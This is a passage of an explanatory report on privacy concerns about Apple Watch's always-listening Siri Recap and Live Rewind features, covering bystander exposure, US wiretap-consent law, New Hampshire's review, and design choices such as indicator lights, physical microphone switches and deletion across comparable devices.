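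The sceptical participants mostly doubted the companies' motives or records. One wondered how DuckDuckGo made money from a free search engine. Another distrusted two of the companies because of news stories he had read. A viewer of Apple's advertisement, whose opinion did not change, said Apple gives customers privacy to convince them that their money is well spent. That viewer could hold this view and still believe everything in the advertisement.

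Shen and colleagues found that short videos about a single feature were the easiest to understand. WhatsApp's advertisement, for example, compared unencrypted text messages to letters carried by pigeon. Apple's showed bidders at an auction competing for a woman's personal data and vanishing as she changed her iPhone settings. Four of the six people who watched Apple's advertisement described in detail the setting that asks apps not to track people, but only one mentioned the protection for email. An always-listening feature has several protections and exceptions to them, so an advertisement that is easy to remember will probably leave some out.

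### Five ways to describe a listening device

Companies and journalists use several stock phrases to describe features such as Siri Recap. Each is accurate in some respect but can also lead people to a false conclusion.

| Phrase | What is accurate | What people might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| "Always listening" | The microphone or speech detector stays on while the feature is active | The device keeps everything it hears |
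| "Ambient" | The feature works in the background, without a command each time | The feature does not depend on a microphone |
| "Takes notes" | The wearer gets a short written account | Someone chose what to write down |
| "Not recorded" | Nobody can play the sound back later | Nothing from the conversation remains |
| "Not even Apple" | Apple designed the system so that its staff cannot read the data | Nobody else can read the summary either |

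None of the experiments in this section tested these phrases on a feature that summarises conversations all day. Seymour and Such studied assistants with a wake word, and Magrizos and colleagues studied privacy policies for wearables. The rest of the evidence comes from websites, apps, advertisements and a fictional data market. The likely effects described below for each phrase are therefore inferences.

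**"Always listening"** is probably the most worrying of the five. When Seymour and Such asked participants to explain the fictional assistant in their own words, many linked listening with recording. This isn't strong evidence that people generally confuse the two, because the description they had read said the device kept a recording of the last five seconds. But the phrase gives people no reason to think the device discards anything. Its advantage is making clear that a microphone is on.

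The word "ambient" may cause less worry simply because it conveys less. If people react only to practices they notice, as *Bolder is Better* suggests, a vague word could help sell a product. The buyer might then be more surprised when the first summary appears, and a company that looked only at sales figures would miss that reaction.

"Takes notes" compares an unfamiliar technology to something people already understand, as Seymour and Such recommend, and the pigeon advertisement shows how well one simple comparison can work. But people know that human note-takers pay attention to the conversation and that others can usually see them writing. Neither was true when Joseph Cox's watch summarised other customers' conversations in the café.

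"Not recorded" is likely to reassure people, and it fits the design if "recorded" has Apple's narrow meaning of stored sound. Yet Seymour and Such, writing for ordinary readers, called a five-second buffer a recording. Apple avoids that word for a buffer that can hold 15 seconds, so some readers could feel misled. "The sound is deleted and a written summary is kept" would be longer but much harder to misunderstand.

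Apple's descriptions of Siri raised a similar problem in 2021. Seymour and Such quote its announcement that the audio of requests would be "processed on your iPhone or iPad by default". This covers only the audio, and Apple keeps transcripts of what people ask Siri, but many readers would assume that it covered their words too.

**"Not even Apple"** comes closest to what Agahari and colleagues recommend, because it names a party that cannot read the data and gives experts a claim to check. It also addresses the suspicion that the company itself is listening. The bulletproof glass research suggests that the phrase could either lower or raise trust. It might make people think about Apple reading their conversations when they hadn't before, or it might persuade them that Apple had given up some power for their benefit.

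A company could also write, "We care about your conversations, and we never record them." Judging by the results on shopping sites, this might well increase trust. A plainer version might read, "Your watch listens for conversations while this feature is on. It deletes the sound, sends shortened text to our servers, and saves a summary on your devices." This gives people far more to base a decision on, but it doesn't say the company cares, and it draws attention to the microphone and the servers, so fewer people might turn the feature on.

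To find out which wording is better, a researcher would have to measure both trust and understanding. Participants could read about two products, one that deletes the sound and one that uploads and keeps it, both described in the style under test. Good wording would leave people trusting the first product clearly more than the second and able to say correctly what each one keeps. In the Delft experiment, trust in the data buyers differed by 0.04 points on a five-point scale between the real and the invented technology. Wording that raised trust in both products equally might increase sales but would not help people choose between them.

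## What the protections leave out for people nearby

Apple promises that only the wearer can read a Siri Recap summary. That restriction keeps Apple, hackers and other apps out of the wearer's conversations, but it does little for bystanders, whose speech ends up in a device that someone else owns or wears. People tell a colleague or a partner things assuming the listener will forget most of the details. With Siri Recap, that listener may be the wearer, who can read a summary of the conversation later.

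A threat model is the list of people a protection has to keep out. Apple's includes thieves, app developers, whoever runs the servers and Apple itself. It can't include the wearer, because the feature exists to let the wearer read the summaries.

### What one watch picked up in a weekend

Cox had worn his watch for the whole Thanksgiving weekend before he visited the café where it summarised the barista's conversations. He had set Siri Recap to listen all day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Apple Watch Siri Recap Summarized Conversations the Wearer Wasn't Part Of* (2026). The watch picked up his plans for cooking, but also his partner's therapy session and parts of a phone call the partner took in another room. The therapy summary included specifics of the session. The partner said "Oh Jesus" on seeing it, and also said that it did not reflect the session accurately.

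The table compares the test with what Apple says about the feature.

| Apple's statement | Aim or guarantee | What Cox's test showed |
|---|---|---|
| Siri Recap prioritises conversations the wearer takes part in | Aim | It summarised other people's conversations in the café and at home |
| It focuses on the conversation most audible to the wearer | Aim | It picked up parts of a call in another room |
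| It leaves out certain sensitive information | Aim | No clear contradiction, since Apple's list does not mention health or therapy |
| It makes no audio recording | Guarantee | No contradiction |
| It does not identify speakers | Guarantee | No contradiction, but Cox knew whose therapy session it was |
| Only the wearer can read the synced summaries | Guarantee | No contradiction, and Cox was the wearer |

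A watch that prioritises the wearer's conversations can still include other people's, especially when the wearer is silent. Cox was typing while the barista talked to customers, so there may have been nothing of his to rank higher. In one of Apple's own examples, a lecture in a quiet room, the wearer says nothing and the watch summarises what the lecturer says. Software that can do this can also follow a barista talking near a silent customer. The test therefore conflicts more clearly with the purpose Apple describes than with Apple's exact words.

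Siri Recap pauses in some situations, such as while the wearer listens to something through headphones paired to the phone or watch. But these pauses depend on what the wearer is doing, so it doesn't pause when a partner closes the door to take a call.

Only the wearer can edit, delete or keep a summary, so the partner in Cox's test could only ask him to delete the therapy summary. Appealing to Apple would not help, because the encryption that stops Apple from reading a summary also stops it from finding and removing one. Because the wearer can edit the text, a bystander also can't be sure that a summary of their words is still the one the software wrote.

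### The critics' case

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, objects to treating privacy as an individual customer's choice. In Whittaker (2026), *Watch what you say*, EFF privacy activist Thorin Klosowski says that Apple's approach protects its customers' data but does little for anyone else, and that privacy depends on social contracts as much as on personal choices. Klosowski (2026), in *Tech Companies Are Trying to Shift the Entire Concept of Privacy (Again)*, calls privacy a "team sport" and groups the Apple Watch with camera glasses, pendants and rings as devices whose buyers' choices also affect strangers, colleagues and family. Klosowski overstates the case by describing every Apple Watch as a transcription machine, since the features run on only two models and only after the wearer turns them on. The main argument still holds because bystanders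 have no say in that choice.

Several critics accept Apple's engineering but still object to the feature. Glenn Fleishman, in Six Colors, found the technical measures well thought out but still had social, legal and safety concerns. Michael Tsai's *Audio Intelligence* (2026), a running collection of reactions, includes Fleishman's comment on the last item in Apple's list of protections for people nearby, in which Apple asks wearers to "consider those around you where conversations might be private or sensitive". Fleishman thinks a feature that needs this warning should not go on sale in its present form. Unlike the other items, the warning describes what Apple hopes the wearer will do, and nothing enforces it.

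The same collection quotes Wiley Hodges, who praises Apple for making the features optional and letting people schedule them, then asks, "So why do they creep me out?" He answers that the features still leave an enduring record and leave other people in the room unsure what is happening.

Seymour, Coté and Such (2023), in *Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice*, consulted experts on how voice assistants should ask their users for permission. The paper draws on earlier work that describes valid consent as voluntary, informed, specific, possible to withdraw and not burdensome. Nobody asked the barista for consent, so none of these conditions could be met.

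Asking people nearby for permission would not solve everything either. Seymour and colleagues recount the criticism that Alexa's spoken permission requests put people under pressure by giving them only eight seconds to reply. A barista with a queue of customers would face similar pressure if one of them asked, "Do you mind if my watch takes notes?" Refusing takes more effort than agreeing and may offend the customer. To withdraw consent afterwards, the barista would have to find the customer again.

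### Do the replies work?

Apple's comparison of summaries to jotted notes has some merit. People have always kept diaries, and they don't need a friend's permission to write down what the friend said over dinner. Anyone who talks to another person takes the risk that their words will be remembered. A short summary that omits the speaker's tone and exact wording is arguably closer to an ordinary memory than to a recording, and it may be less embarrassing than a detailed diary entry.

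This is a good reply as far as the wearer's own conversations go, but it ignores the effort of writing notes. Because of that effort, people write down very little. Suppose a wearer has 15 conversations a day and keeps each summary for the maximum of seven days before automatic deletion:

15 × 7 = 105 summaries on the phone at any time

Few people have ever kept notes on their last 105 conversations. Em, a privacy writer whom Whittaker also interviewed, says that anyone can take notes on every conversation, but this technology makes it normal "at all time and in every context".

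For the therapy session, the comparison works against Apple. If Cox had stood outside the door and written down what his partner told the therapist, most people would have called it a betrayal, even if his notes were brief. The watch did this without Cox intending it, so he is less to blame, but his partner's loss of privacy is much the same.

Apple's next protection is that it does not label speakers. This most clearly helps strangers, because a summary of what a group of friends did while drunk can do little harm if it names no one and the reader never knew who they were. Without labels, it is also harder to search for everything one person has said and build a profile of them.

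But the people with the most at stake are often those the wearer knows. Cox did not need a speaker label to know whose therapy session the watch had summarised. In any two-person conversation, the wearer can work out who said what by remembering their own side. The blog post *New Apple Watches have ears* adds that tape recordings didn't label speakers either, and people still considered them an intrusion.

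Leaving out labels may even cause the watch to capture more strangers. Tangermann cites Victoria Song of The Verge, who found that Siri Recap struggles to tell when the wearer is taking part in a conversation because it does not learn the wearer's voice. Song's watch summarised TikTok videos as though they were part of her life. Recognising the wearer's voice would not require identifying anyone else, and "Hey Siri" has long compared speech with samples from a phone's owner. Apple may have good reasons not to do the same with all-day listening, but as a result the software has trouble ignoring the conversations that bystanders would most want it to ignore.

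Critics most often pass over the reply that some people need help with hearing or memory. One reader commented on *Audio Intelligence* that accessibility came to mind before privacy. Someone who is hard of hearing may miss half of what a doctor says in a noisy clinic, and seeing the last 15 seconds as text could save them from asking the doctor to repeat it a third time. Someone with a poor memory may forget by evening what their daughter told them at lunch. These people may need the feature to take part in a conversation at all. A rule requiring them to ask permission each time would force them to keep telling strangers about a disability.

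These needs count strongly against banning such devices, but they concern what other people say to the wearer. A person with memory loss gains nothing from a summary of a neighbour's phone call, so these needs justify Live Rewind and summaries of the wearer's own conversations much better than they justify what happened in the café. Errors are also more dangerous for these users. Cox's partner remembered the therapy session and so could say that the summary was wrong. Someone who relies on the watch to remember is less able to spot a mistake, and Apple advises people to confirm important details with whoever was there.

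Tsai also quotes a different defence from John Gruber, a writer who covers Apple. Gruber was walking home through Philadelphia with a friend, who stopped to ask how many cameras they were on. They counted seven or eight. Gruber expects personal devices that capture sound to become as common as cameras, and he would rather Apple set a restrained example than leave such devices to companies that keep all-day recordings. The feature is also restricted to a watch and listens only while the watch is unlocked on someone's wrist, so nobody can hide one in a conference room and collect summaries of a meeting they did not attend.

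The restriction on planting the device is a real protection that a phone app could not easily match. But it guarantees only that the wearer is nearby, and Cox was nearby when the watch picked up a call from another room. The argument about setting an example is a prediction, and so is Whittaker's opposite fear that Apple's size will encourage other companies to make cheaper and less secure versions. Both could turn out to be right. Gruber's comparison with cameras doesn't fit American law well because, as Fleishman notes, the rules for capturing sound are very different from those for filming in public.

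### What bystanders want, and whether they speak differently

The barista might not agree with the critics who speak for bystanders. The closest research concerned cameras. For *In Situ with Bystanders of Augmented Reality Glasses*, Denning, Dehlawi and Kohno (2014) ran 12 field sessions in cafés and interviewed 31 people about augmented reality glasses that someone near them was wearing. Most of the bystanders were indifferent or negative. How acceptable they found recording depended partly on what they were doing at the time. They were interested in being asked for permission and in devices that could block recording.

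A study of 31 café customers can't show how common each view is, and people may feel differently about a written summary than about video. The study does suggest that some people in public places object while others are indifferent. Both may be sitting near the wearer, who can't tell them apart without asking.

Many critics go further and predict that people will start to watch what they say. Cox thinks the new features may bring an age in which no comment is ephemeral. James Xander, another writer in Tsai's collection, argues that the technology need not be abused to change how people behave, because "The possibility is enough." One commenter there says they might refuse to talk to people who don't turn off their watch first. None of these remarks measures how people actually behave. The commenter describes only a possible intention, and people often fail to carry out even firm ones.

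The idea that a possibility might be enough is at least plausible, because few people would have to use the feature before those who meet many strangers could expect to encounter it. Suppose that one customer in 50 wears a watch with Siri Recap turned on, and that a barista serves 200 customers in a shift. The chance that at least one of them is wearing such a watch is:

$$1 - 0.98^{200} \approx 0.98$$

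The one-in-50 figure is invented and probably high for now. Apple has shipped more than 280 million smartwatches, as Cox notes, but only the newest models can run the feature. If the figure is instead one customer in 1,000, the chance falls to about 18%.

For *Long-Term Effects of Ubiquitous Surveillance in the Home*, Oulasvirta and colleagues (2012) installed video cameras with microphones in ten households and logged how the residents used their computers, phones and televisions. Over six months, the residents took steps to keep some of their behaviour private. The researchers also found that people can gradually get used to surveillance even if they oppose it.

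The participants were volunteers who knew they were being recorded by cameras as well as microphones, so the study can't show how much a listening watch would change a chat between friends. But it suggests that fewer complaints over time wouldn't necessarily mean that people had accepted the watches. Self-reports from the Canadian focus groups on voice assistants are also consistent with the critics' predictions, since one participant avoided discussing medical matters with their parents near a phone. To measure the effect directly, researchers could ask pairs of friends to talk about their week, tell half the pairs that a watch on the table was summarising the conversation, and compare what each group was willing to discuss.

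### Whose consent US law requires

In the United States, the federal Wiretap Act makes it a crime to intentionally intercept a spoken conversation with a device if the speakers reasonably expect that nobody is doing so. Its one-party consent exception applies if the person using the device takes part in the conversation or if one participant has agreed, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or another legal wrong. Some states, including California, Washington and New Hampshire, have all-party consent laws, which require everyone in the conversation to agree. Cox (2026) writes in *State Attorneys General Are Looking Into Apple Watch's Always Listening AI Features* that the rules can also differ between phone calls and in-person conversations.

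Even in a state that requires only one party's consent, a wearer's own consent may not cover everything the device captures. It would be enough for Cox's chat with the barista, because he was a party to it. But he was not a party to the barista's conversations with other customers, and none of them had agreed to anything. If summarising counts as interception, capturing those conversations could be unlawful.

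Much would depend on where people were speaking. California's law protects "confidential" communications, which exclude conversations the speakers could reasonably expect others to overhear. A patient's conversation with a therapist would almost certainly count as confidential, but a chat across a café counter might well not. Intention matters too, and a wearer who believed Apple's description could argue that they never meant to capture other people's conversations. That argument would weaken once the wearer had read a few such summaries and left the feature on.

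It is unsettled whether a device that transcribes speech but stores no sound intercepts or records a conversation. The federal definition of interception covers using a device to acquire the contents of a communication, and does not mention storage. "Contents" includes the substance or meaning of what someone said. A summary seems to fit that definition easily, since its purpose is to give the wearer the substance.

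A defender could answer that no person can access the sound, and that the wearer receives only new text, which a model wrote and which may be wrong. The defender could add that the wearer had already heard any conversation they took part in. This second argument would not apply to the customers in the café, because the summaries included some details that Cox had not consciously heard.

Another difficulty is whether state laws that refer to "recording" cover transcription. *New Apple Watches have ears* argues that a transcription is a type of recording even if the device later discards it. This fits ordinary English, since people record things in writing. But if every written account counted as a recording, a court would have to explain why someone may lawfully type notes on a phone but not let the phone write them. The most likely answer is that these laws concern devices that listen.

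Illinois's eavesdropping law forbids people to secretly intercept, record or transcribe other people's private electronic communications. For private spoken conversations between other people, it refers to using a device to overhear, transmit or record them, but doesn't mention transcribing. A wearer's lawyer could argue that the legislature left the word out deliberately, and a bystander's lawyer could reply that a watch has to overhear a conversation before it can transcribe it. One of Tsai's readers suspected that the people who wrote consent laws had never imagined a secret transcript without a recording.

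According to Whittaker, Bloomberg reported within days of Apple's announcement that lawyers saw conflicts with the law in several states. AppleInsider's *Apple Watch owners face a legal gray area when using Audio Intelligence* (2026) says the watch's owner is responsible for complying with state wiretapping laws. *New Apple Watches have ears* calls it unfair that someone might have to defend a transcription made innocently and with Apple's encouragement, and suggests that Apple should cover its customers' legal costs.

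### New Hampshire's review

New Hampshire is the first state known to be examining the features. Everyone in a conversation there has to agree before anyone may record it, as Dellinger (2026) points out in *State AGs Have Some Questions About the Always-Listening Apple Watch*. The state's wiretapping law is also unusually broad. It counts acquiring the contents of a conversation as interception, as well as recording them, so storing no sound is a weaker defense for Apple.

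In an emailed statement that Cox published on 7 December 2026, Michael Garrity, deputy chief of staff at the New Hampshire Department of Justice, wrote that the department's Data Privacy Unit "is actively reviewing this matter". The unit had been in contact with Apple about the technology and its possible implications under state law. Garrity expressed concern about technology that may "capture or retain audio" without people's knowledge or consent. Apple's guarantee covers retaining audio but not capturing it. The department had not accused Apple or any wearer of breaking the law, and Garrity would not comment further. Apple did not provide a statement, according to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技's *戴手表就能录下咖啡馆邻桌聊天* (2026).

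Only the New Hampshire attorney general's office confirmed a review, though Cox's headline refers to more than one attorney general. A spokesperson for the Illinois attorney general encouraged consumers who might be affected to file complaints, and California's office did not respond. Legislators may act before any court does. Ilana Beller of the consumer group Public Citizen told Cox that she had raised the watch features at a meeting of around 80 state lawmakers and staff from across the country.

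## What companies change in the product, and what it costs in usefulness

Companies can change their listening devices without waiting for lawmakers, who may eventually require changes. They can give people more control over when a device listens, make it easier to see when it is listening, let people switch off the microphone, or limit what is kept afterwards.

Amazon and Plaud made different choices from Apple. Amazon sells Echo speakers and owns Bee, a microphone worn on the wrist that transcribes the wearer's conversations. Plaud sells small wearable recorders, including one that Dell advertises as able to record for 20 hours straight. The table relies mainly on what the makers tell their customers, including Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* for the Echo. The processing entry for Bee comes from ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon acquires a wearable company whose product is always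 listening*, and the one for Plaud comes from Dell's description of an earlier model.

| Product | Trigger | Where processing happens | What remains | Signal to other people | Company's advice on other people's consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siri Recap | Wearer turns it on once, and it then follows a schedule or runs until turned off | Watch, phone, Private Cloud Compute | Summary | None | "Consider" people nearby |
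| Live Rewind | Double-press of the watch's dial | Watch and phone, plus Private Cloud Compute for text the wearer saves or asks Siri about | Text, if the wearer saves it | Chime and full-screen animation | "Consider" people nearby |
| Echo | Wake word or button | Amazon's cloud | Recording and transcript, within limits the owner sets | Blue light, optional tone | None in its answers about recording |
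| Bee | Button press | Mostly the cloud | Transcript and summary | Green light | None in Amazon's description |
| Plaud NotePin S | Holding a button for one second | Outside companies' AI models | Recording, transcript, summary | Red light | Get everyone's consent where the law requires it |

None of these products asks other people for permission, so the device's owner has to. Plaud is the most direct about this. Its privacy policy also promises pop-up requests before it uses sensitive data, but these appear only to the customer, not to other people in the room.

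### Choosing when a device listens

Siri Recap and Live Rewind are off by default, though Tangermann's description of them as "opt-in by default" could suggest otherwise. According to Apple, the wearer has to turn each of them on in the Watch app on the iPhone. The wearer can then set a schedule for Siri Recap, such as "only at work" or "never at night", or switch it on and off by hand. The watch notifies the wearer when a schedule starts or stops the feature.

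Sound Recognition, a related feature that listens for alarms and doorbells, is slightly less strictly opt-in. It turns on automatically on the watch if the wearer already uses it on their iPhone. The wearer therefore agreed to it on a different device, though few people would mind a watch that recognises smoke alarms.

Amazon has gone further by tying a listening setting to an upgrade. When a customer joins Alexa+, its newer AI assistant, Amazon turns on Follow Up Mode on compatible Echo devices. This lets people make another request without repeating the wake word, while a light shows that they can speak. Talking to the speaker becomes more natural, but upgrading the assistant also means that an owner who was comfortable with a speaker that needed the wake word for every request now has one that sometimes doesn't.

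Schedules have a different weakness because time and place are poor guides to what is private. "Only at work" leaves the watch listening when a colleague mentions a diagnosis, and "never at night" leaves it listening during a partner's daytime therapy session. The wearer can pause the feature, but as TechRadar's *If you felt like Amazon could eavesdrop on you before* points out about Bee's mute button, this helps only if the wearer realises that someone is about to say something private. Friends rarely give warning before sharing bad news, so the wearer will often have to delete the text later instead.

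### Lights and chimes

When a wearer uses Live Rewind, the watch plays a chime through its own speaker, even in silent mode or with headphones connected, and shows a full-screen animation and a microphone symbol. Apple says these signals are there to alert people nearby. But the chime sounds only once the 15 seconds of speech are already in the buffer, so someone who recognises it can only object or ask the wearer not to save the text.

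Fortuna notes that Siri Recap runs silently, with no indicator for the people around the wearer. So the watch warns them loudly about 15 seconds of speech but doesn't warn them about a whole day of it. Apple may have left out a chime because hearing one before every conversation would soon become unbearable, but a small light would still be possible.

On an Echo, the light turns blue whenever the speaker sends sound to Amazon. Owners can also turn on a short tone, which some models, such as the Echo Input, play by default. These signals are most useful for catching false activations, and the lights were largely reliable in the 2020 experiment with television dialogue. But a guest facing away from the speaker will miss the light, and on most models won't hear a tone unless the owner has turned it on.

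The colours of indicator lights could also mislead people. A red light on an Echo means that the microphones have no power, but on a Plaud NotePin S, according to Plaud, it means that the device is recording. A visitor who learned from an Echo that red is safe would wrongly conclude that the Plaud wasn't recording.

Bee's light seems to have changed. ConsumerAffairs reported in 2025 that it glowed red when the wearer muted the device and stayed off during recording, so the wearer could confirm that the device was muted, but bystanders could not tell from the light that the microphone was on. Amazon has more recently said that a green light shows when Bee is recording, which is clearly better for bystanders. Plaud prevents wearers from turning off the light on its original NotePin, according to the user guide, though they could still cover it with a scarf.

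Even a light that everyone can see and understand is only as reliable as whatever controls it. In *Powering for Privacy*, Do, Arora and colleagues (2023) point out that attackers can run some webcams without switching on the light beside them. They also explain why people might trust one indicator and not another. The orange dot on an iPhone shows when an app is using the microphone, and Apple has little reason to hide another company's microphone use. A speaker's light doesn't offer that reassurance, because the company people suspect also controls the light. The microphone symbol for Live Rewind has the same problem, since Apple makes both the symbol and the feature.

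TechRadar warned in September 2026 that Apple might face a backlash like the one against Meta's camera glasses. Tangermann objects to the glasses because wearers can film strangers without the strangers noticing. A listening watch may be even harder to notice, because it looks like any other watch and the wearer doesn't have to point it at anyone.

### Switches that people can see or feel

An Echo has a button that cuts power to its microphones. Amazon says this is a hardware limit that no wake word can override. In focus groups on voice assistants, one young Canadian was not certain that Alexa's mute button worked, and others unplugged their speakers. Owners can't see the power being cut. They see only a red light, which would look the same if the button did nothing else.

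Do and colleagues tried to design a microphone whose off state people could check for themselves. They first interviewed ten people who avoided smart speakers because of privacy concerns. The interviewees wanted to be able to see that a microphone was off, and had trouble trusting mute buttons because attackers or the manufacturer could alter the software.

Candid Mic is a wireless microphone without a battery, in a case that opens like a clam shell. Opening the case exposes light sensors that generate electricity, and visible wires carry the power through the hinge to the microphone. Closing the case separates the wires, which cuts the microphone's power. A small display turns from magenta to green when current flows.

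Sixteen people who worried about smart speakers recording them tried both Candid Mic and an Amazon Echo Dot. The comparison covered, in equal parts, whether they believed each device was off when muted and whether they believed it would hear them when they wanted it to.

| Participants' confidence that... | Candid Mic (median) | Echo Dot (median) | Individual ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| the muted microphone cannot hear them | 5 | 2.5 | 14 rated Candid Mic higher, 1 the same, 1 lower |
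| the unmuted microphone can hear them | 4.5 | 5 | 10 rated them the same, 6 rated Candid Mic lower |

Both differences were statistically significant. The first is large, and participants, including some who knew little about electronics, attributed it to seeing the power disconnected. The second is a small loss of usefulness, since six people were less sure the microphone would work when they needed it. Some also worried that it would break, and one said opening the lid felt like more work than pressing a button.

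The comparison was somewhat unfair to the Echo. A video explained how to use and mute each device, and participants could see Candid Mic's wires disconnect. But the researchers did not tell them that the Echo also cuts the power to its microphones, so the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing a disconnection from the effect of knowing about one. Do and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that people with a computer science background were overrepresented.

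The study's own setup supports the participants who remained sceptical. The working prototype was too sensitive to its position and the lighting for people to use freely, so the researchers picked up participants' commands with a separate, hidden microphone, and someone behind a one-way mirror passed them on to Alexa. A hidden battery powered the display. One participant looked at the separated wires and said that "potentially it could be deception". The setup was deceptive, although the researchers explained everything afterwards. Seeing a broken wire can convince people that one microphone is off, but it can't rule out another. A visible switch would not have protected buyers of Google's Nest Secure either, because they did not know that it contained a microphone.

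Several participants said they would stay suspicious of any microphone from a manufacturer they didn't trust. Do and colleagues suggest letting people buy a microphone from one company and attach it to another company's speaker, which would have no built-in microphone. This applies the reasoning behind the iPhone's orange dot to hardware. A separate microphone would make the speaker less convenient and probably more expensive.

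Do, Wu and colleagues (2026) later generalised from Candid Mic and two other prototypes in *Physically-intuitive Privacy and Security*. They propose that people should control a sensor through a physical action they already understand, such as covering a lens. People should also be able to perceive whether the sensor is on, through a sign that always matches its actual state. The sensor should work only when they intend it to, so it should take a deliberate act to turn on and should turn itself off.

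One prototype is a webcam cover that turns opaque automatically when a video call ends and clears only when the user presses a button. In an experiment with 20 people who already used webcam covers, participants trusted it more than a manual cover, partly because they no longer had to remember to close it. The other is a contactless tag, like those in door keys, with a gap in its antenna. Pressing the tag pushes a red conductive liquid across the gap to connect the antenna, and letting go disconnects it. The tag increased trust among 17 participants.

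In all three experiments, people tested the researchers' own prototypes, and trust meant confidence that the control would work as expected, which is close to what trust researchers call competence. A person could be sure that a microphone is off when closed and still not know what the company does with the speech it picks up when open.

Ahmad, Akter and colleagues found similar results in a larger online experiment with 261 people, which tested several voice assistant designs. People judged devices with built-in physical controls to be more trustworthy and easier to use than devices with controls they couldn't touch. They were responding to virtual prototypes, so the results reflect first impressions rather than months of use at home.

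Chandrasekaran, Banerjee and colleagues took two add-on devices into 24 households, one that jams a speaker's microphones and one that cuts its power. The advantage of an add-on is that the speaker's maker doesn't control it. But Do and colleagues note that jamming does not always block speech completely, and that after cutting the power, the owner has to wait for the speaker to restart.

These ideas would be difficult to apply to Siri Recap, because its main attraction is that it works without the wearer doing anything, whereas the 2026 principles call for a deliberate act each time. Bee and the Plaud recorders come closer to the principles because they have start buttons, even though they keep more of what people say. Live Rewind falls in between, because the wearer has to press the dial to see any text but the buffer captures sound regardless. Physical controls do little for bystanders,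 such as a barista who can't switch off a customer's watch. Do and colleagues limit their principles to devices that people own and can operate themselves.

### Deleting what a device has kept

Deletion is meant for people who accept that a device heard them but don't want a lasting record. Amazon lets Echo owners delete recordings and transcripts by hand, or automatically after 3 or 18 months. Owners can also choose not to save recordings. Amazon then deletes the audio after processing each request, but keeps the transcript for 30 days after the owner's last interaction in that chat, unless the owner deletes it sooner.

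Amazon lists several other exceptions. Deletion takes time, and until it is complete Amazon may keep using the data to personalise Alexa's responses. Amazon may also keep copies that no longer identify the owner, and systems it has already trained on the data. If an owner reports a problem or marks a response with a thumbs-down, Amazon keeps a copy of the related text. Someone who uses the thumbs-down to complain about a false activation could therefore cause Amazon to keep words it should never have captured.

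Alexa's voice ID feature, which recognises who is speaking, depends on stored recordings. If an owner chooses not to save any, Amazon deletes the household's voice IDs and the feature stops working.

Apple's support page is unclear about whether summaries delete automatically. One heading reads "Your data auto-deletes if you take no action", but the text beneath it says that summaries "can be set to" delete after up to seven days, which suggests that the wearer has to choose this setting. Axios reported that summaries delete themselves after seven days unless the wearer saves them. It is safer to check the setting than to count on automatic deletion. Live Rewind does discard its text if the wearer takes no action.

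How long Bee stores a conversation has depended on the wearer's plan. Its FAQ lists 14 days of storage on the free plan and unlimited storage for $11.99 a month, and only the paid plan includes transcripts. A friend who talks to the wearer probably doesn't know which plan they are on. Amazon advertises Bee as finding patterns across months of conversations, such as commitments made on Mondays and forgotten by Fridays. A product like that gets better the longer it keeps data, so deleting everything after a week would remove much of what customers pay for.

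Plaud's original NotePin deletes a recording after transferring it. This helps if the wearer loses the pin, but the recording still exists in the place it was transferred to.

### What Siri Recap's limits cost the wearer

Apple limits what the software produces. Siri Recap writes short summaries, doesn't label speakers, and omits certain sensitive details. Reviewers who tried the beta generally accepted that these limits protect privacy but found that they made the feature less useful.

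*Siri Recap im Alltagstest* (Bergmann, 2026) reports on a week-long test in which Natalie Lung of Bloomberg compared Siri Recap with Bee. Lung had the watch listen to Apple's quarterly earnings call. Siri Recap reduced the call to 16 bullet points and left out the folding iPhone Duo and two topics that came up several times, supply shortages and memory prices. Bee kept a much more detailed account.

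A results call is a hard test because it contains so many facts, and Apple never promised a detailed record. But the summary omitted main topics, so a wearer who relied on it would have had a poor idea of the call. The test can't show how far privacy was responsible, because the topics could have been lost either when the phone condensed the transcript or when the server wrote the summary. A better model might keep them without keeping any more words.

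Leaving out speaker labels keeps people's words from being collected under their names, but it can also make the notes unclear about who agreed to do what. Suppose two colleagues, Ana and Ben, agree in a meeting that Ana will write to the client and Ben will check the budget. If neither says the other's name, the summary might read "Write to client. Check budget." The wearer may remember who took which task, but needed the summary in case they didn't.

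Because Siri Recap does not learn the wearer's voice, it also mistakes other people's speech for part of the wearer's life, as it did with Victoria Song's TikTok videos. Apple pauses the feature when the wearer uses headphones, but that doesn't help with videos that play out loud. The pause also makes the feature less useful because it applies to phone and FaceTime calls. Someone who works from home with headphones on would get no summaries of their meetings, though they might still get one of a video they played out loud at lunch.

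Learning the wearer's voice would probably help, because the software could then ignore exchanges in which the wearer says nothing. But it would still mistake talking back to a video for a conversation, and it would miss a real one in which the wearer listens quietly to a doctor. Bee had similar trouble despite keeping more. In 2025 ConsumerAffairs cited reports that it mistook background media for real speech and generated "memories" of conversations that never happened.

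Other reviewers largely agreed with Lung and Song. MacRumors tested Siri Recap for two weeks and found that the privacy safeguards limit its usefulness. After one day, AppleInsider's *Hands on* (2026) compared the features to "checked boxes", despite their clear privacy boundaries. These were short tests of unfinished software, and professional gadget reviewers are used to taking their own notes. Someone with a poor memory might value a vague summary more than they did.

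### Why a less useful feature is harder to justify

People accept some intrusion from a device if it is useful enough, even when it belongs to someone else. Few would object to a hearing aid, which also picks up strangers' voices. The wearer of a listening watch gets the benefit, but people nearby share the intrusion. If the watch becomes less useful but listens just as much, the wearer will find it harder to explain to a friend why it needs to be on.

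Suppose a wearer collects 105 summaries in a week and finds two of them useful. The watch has processed the other 103 conversations without benefit to the wearer. Better summaries might raise the number of useful ones to 20 without any more listening.

Apple's short summaries without labels are less useful to the wearer, but they also expose less about everyone else, so the trade may still be fair. Apple's choice not to learn the wearer's voice is harder to defend on these grounds, because it protects the wearer's own voice data but makes the summaries less useful and gives strangers less privacy.

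Tangermann suggests, half seriously, that the weaknesses might be a good thing, because nobody should want a covert device to be good at spying. They do offer some privacy, since a disappointing feature will attract fewer wearers and a vague summary of a stranger's chat does less damage than an accurate one. But this protection is unreliable, because the watch in Cox's test was vague about some conversations yet gave specifics of a therapy session, and a software update could make it more accurate while it still captures the same people.

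Usefulness may also affect whether people keep a device. In a study by Khatun and her co-authors, smart-home owners were more inclined to keep using a device if they thought its benefits were worth the privacy risks. A company could therefore lose users by making a device less useful, even if its privacy protections stayed the same.

### What people do with the controls

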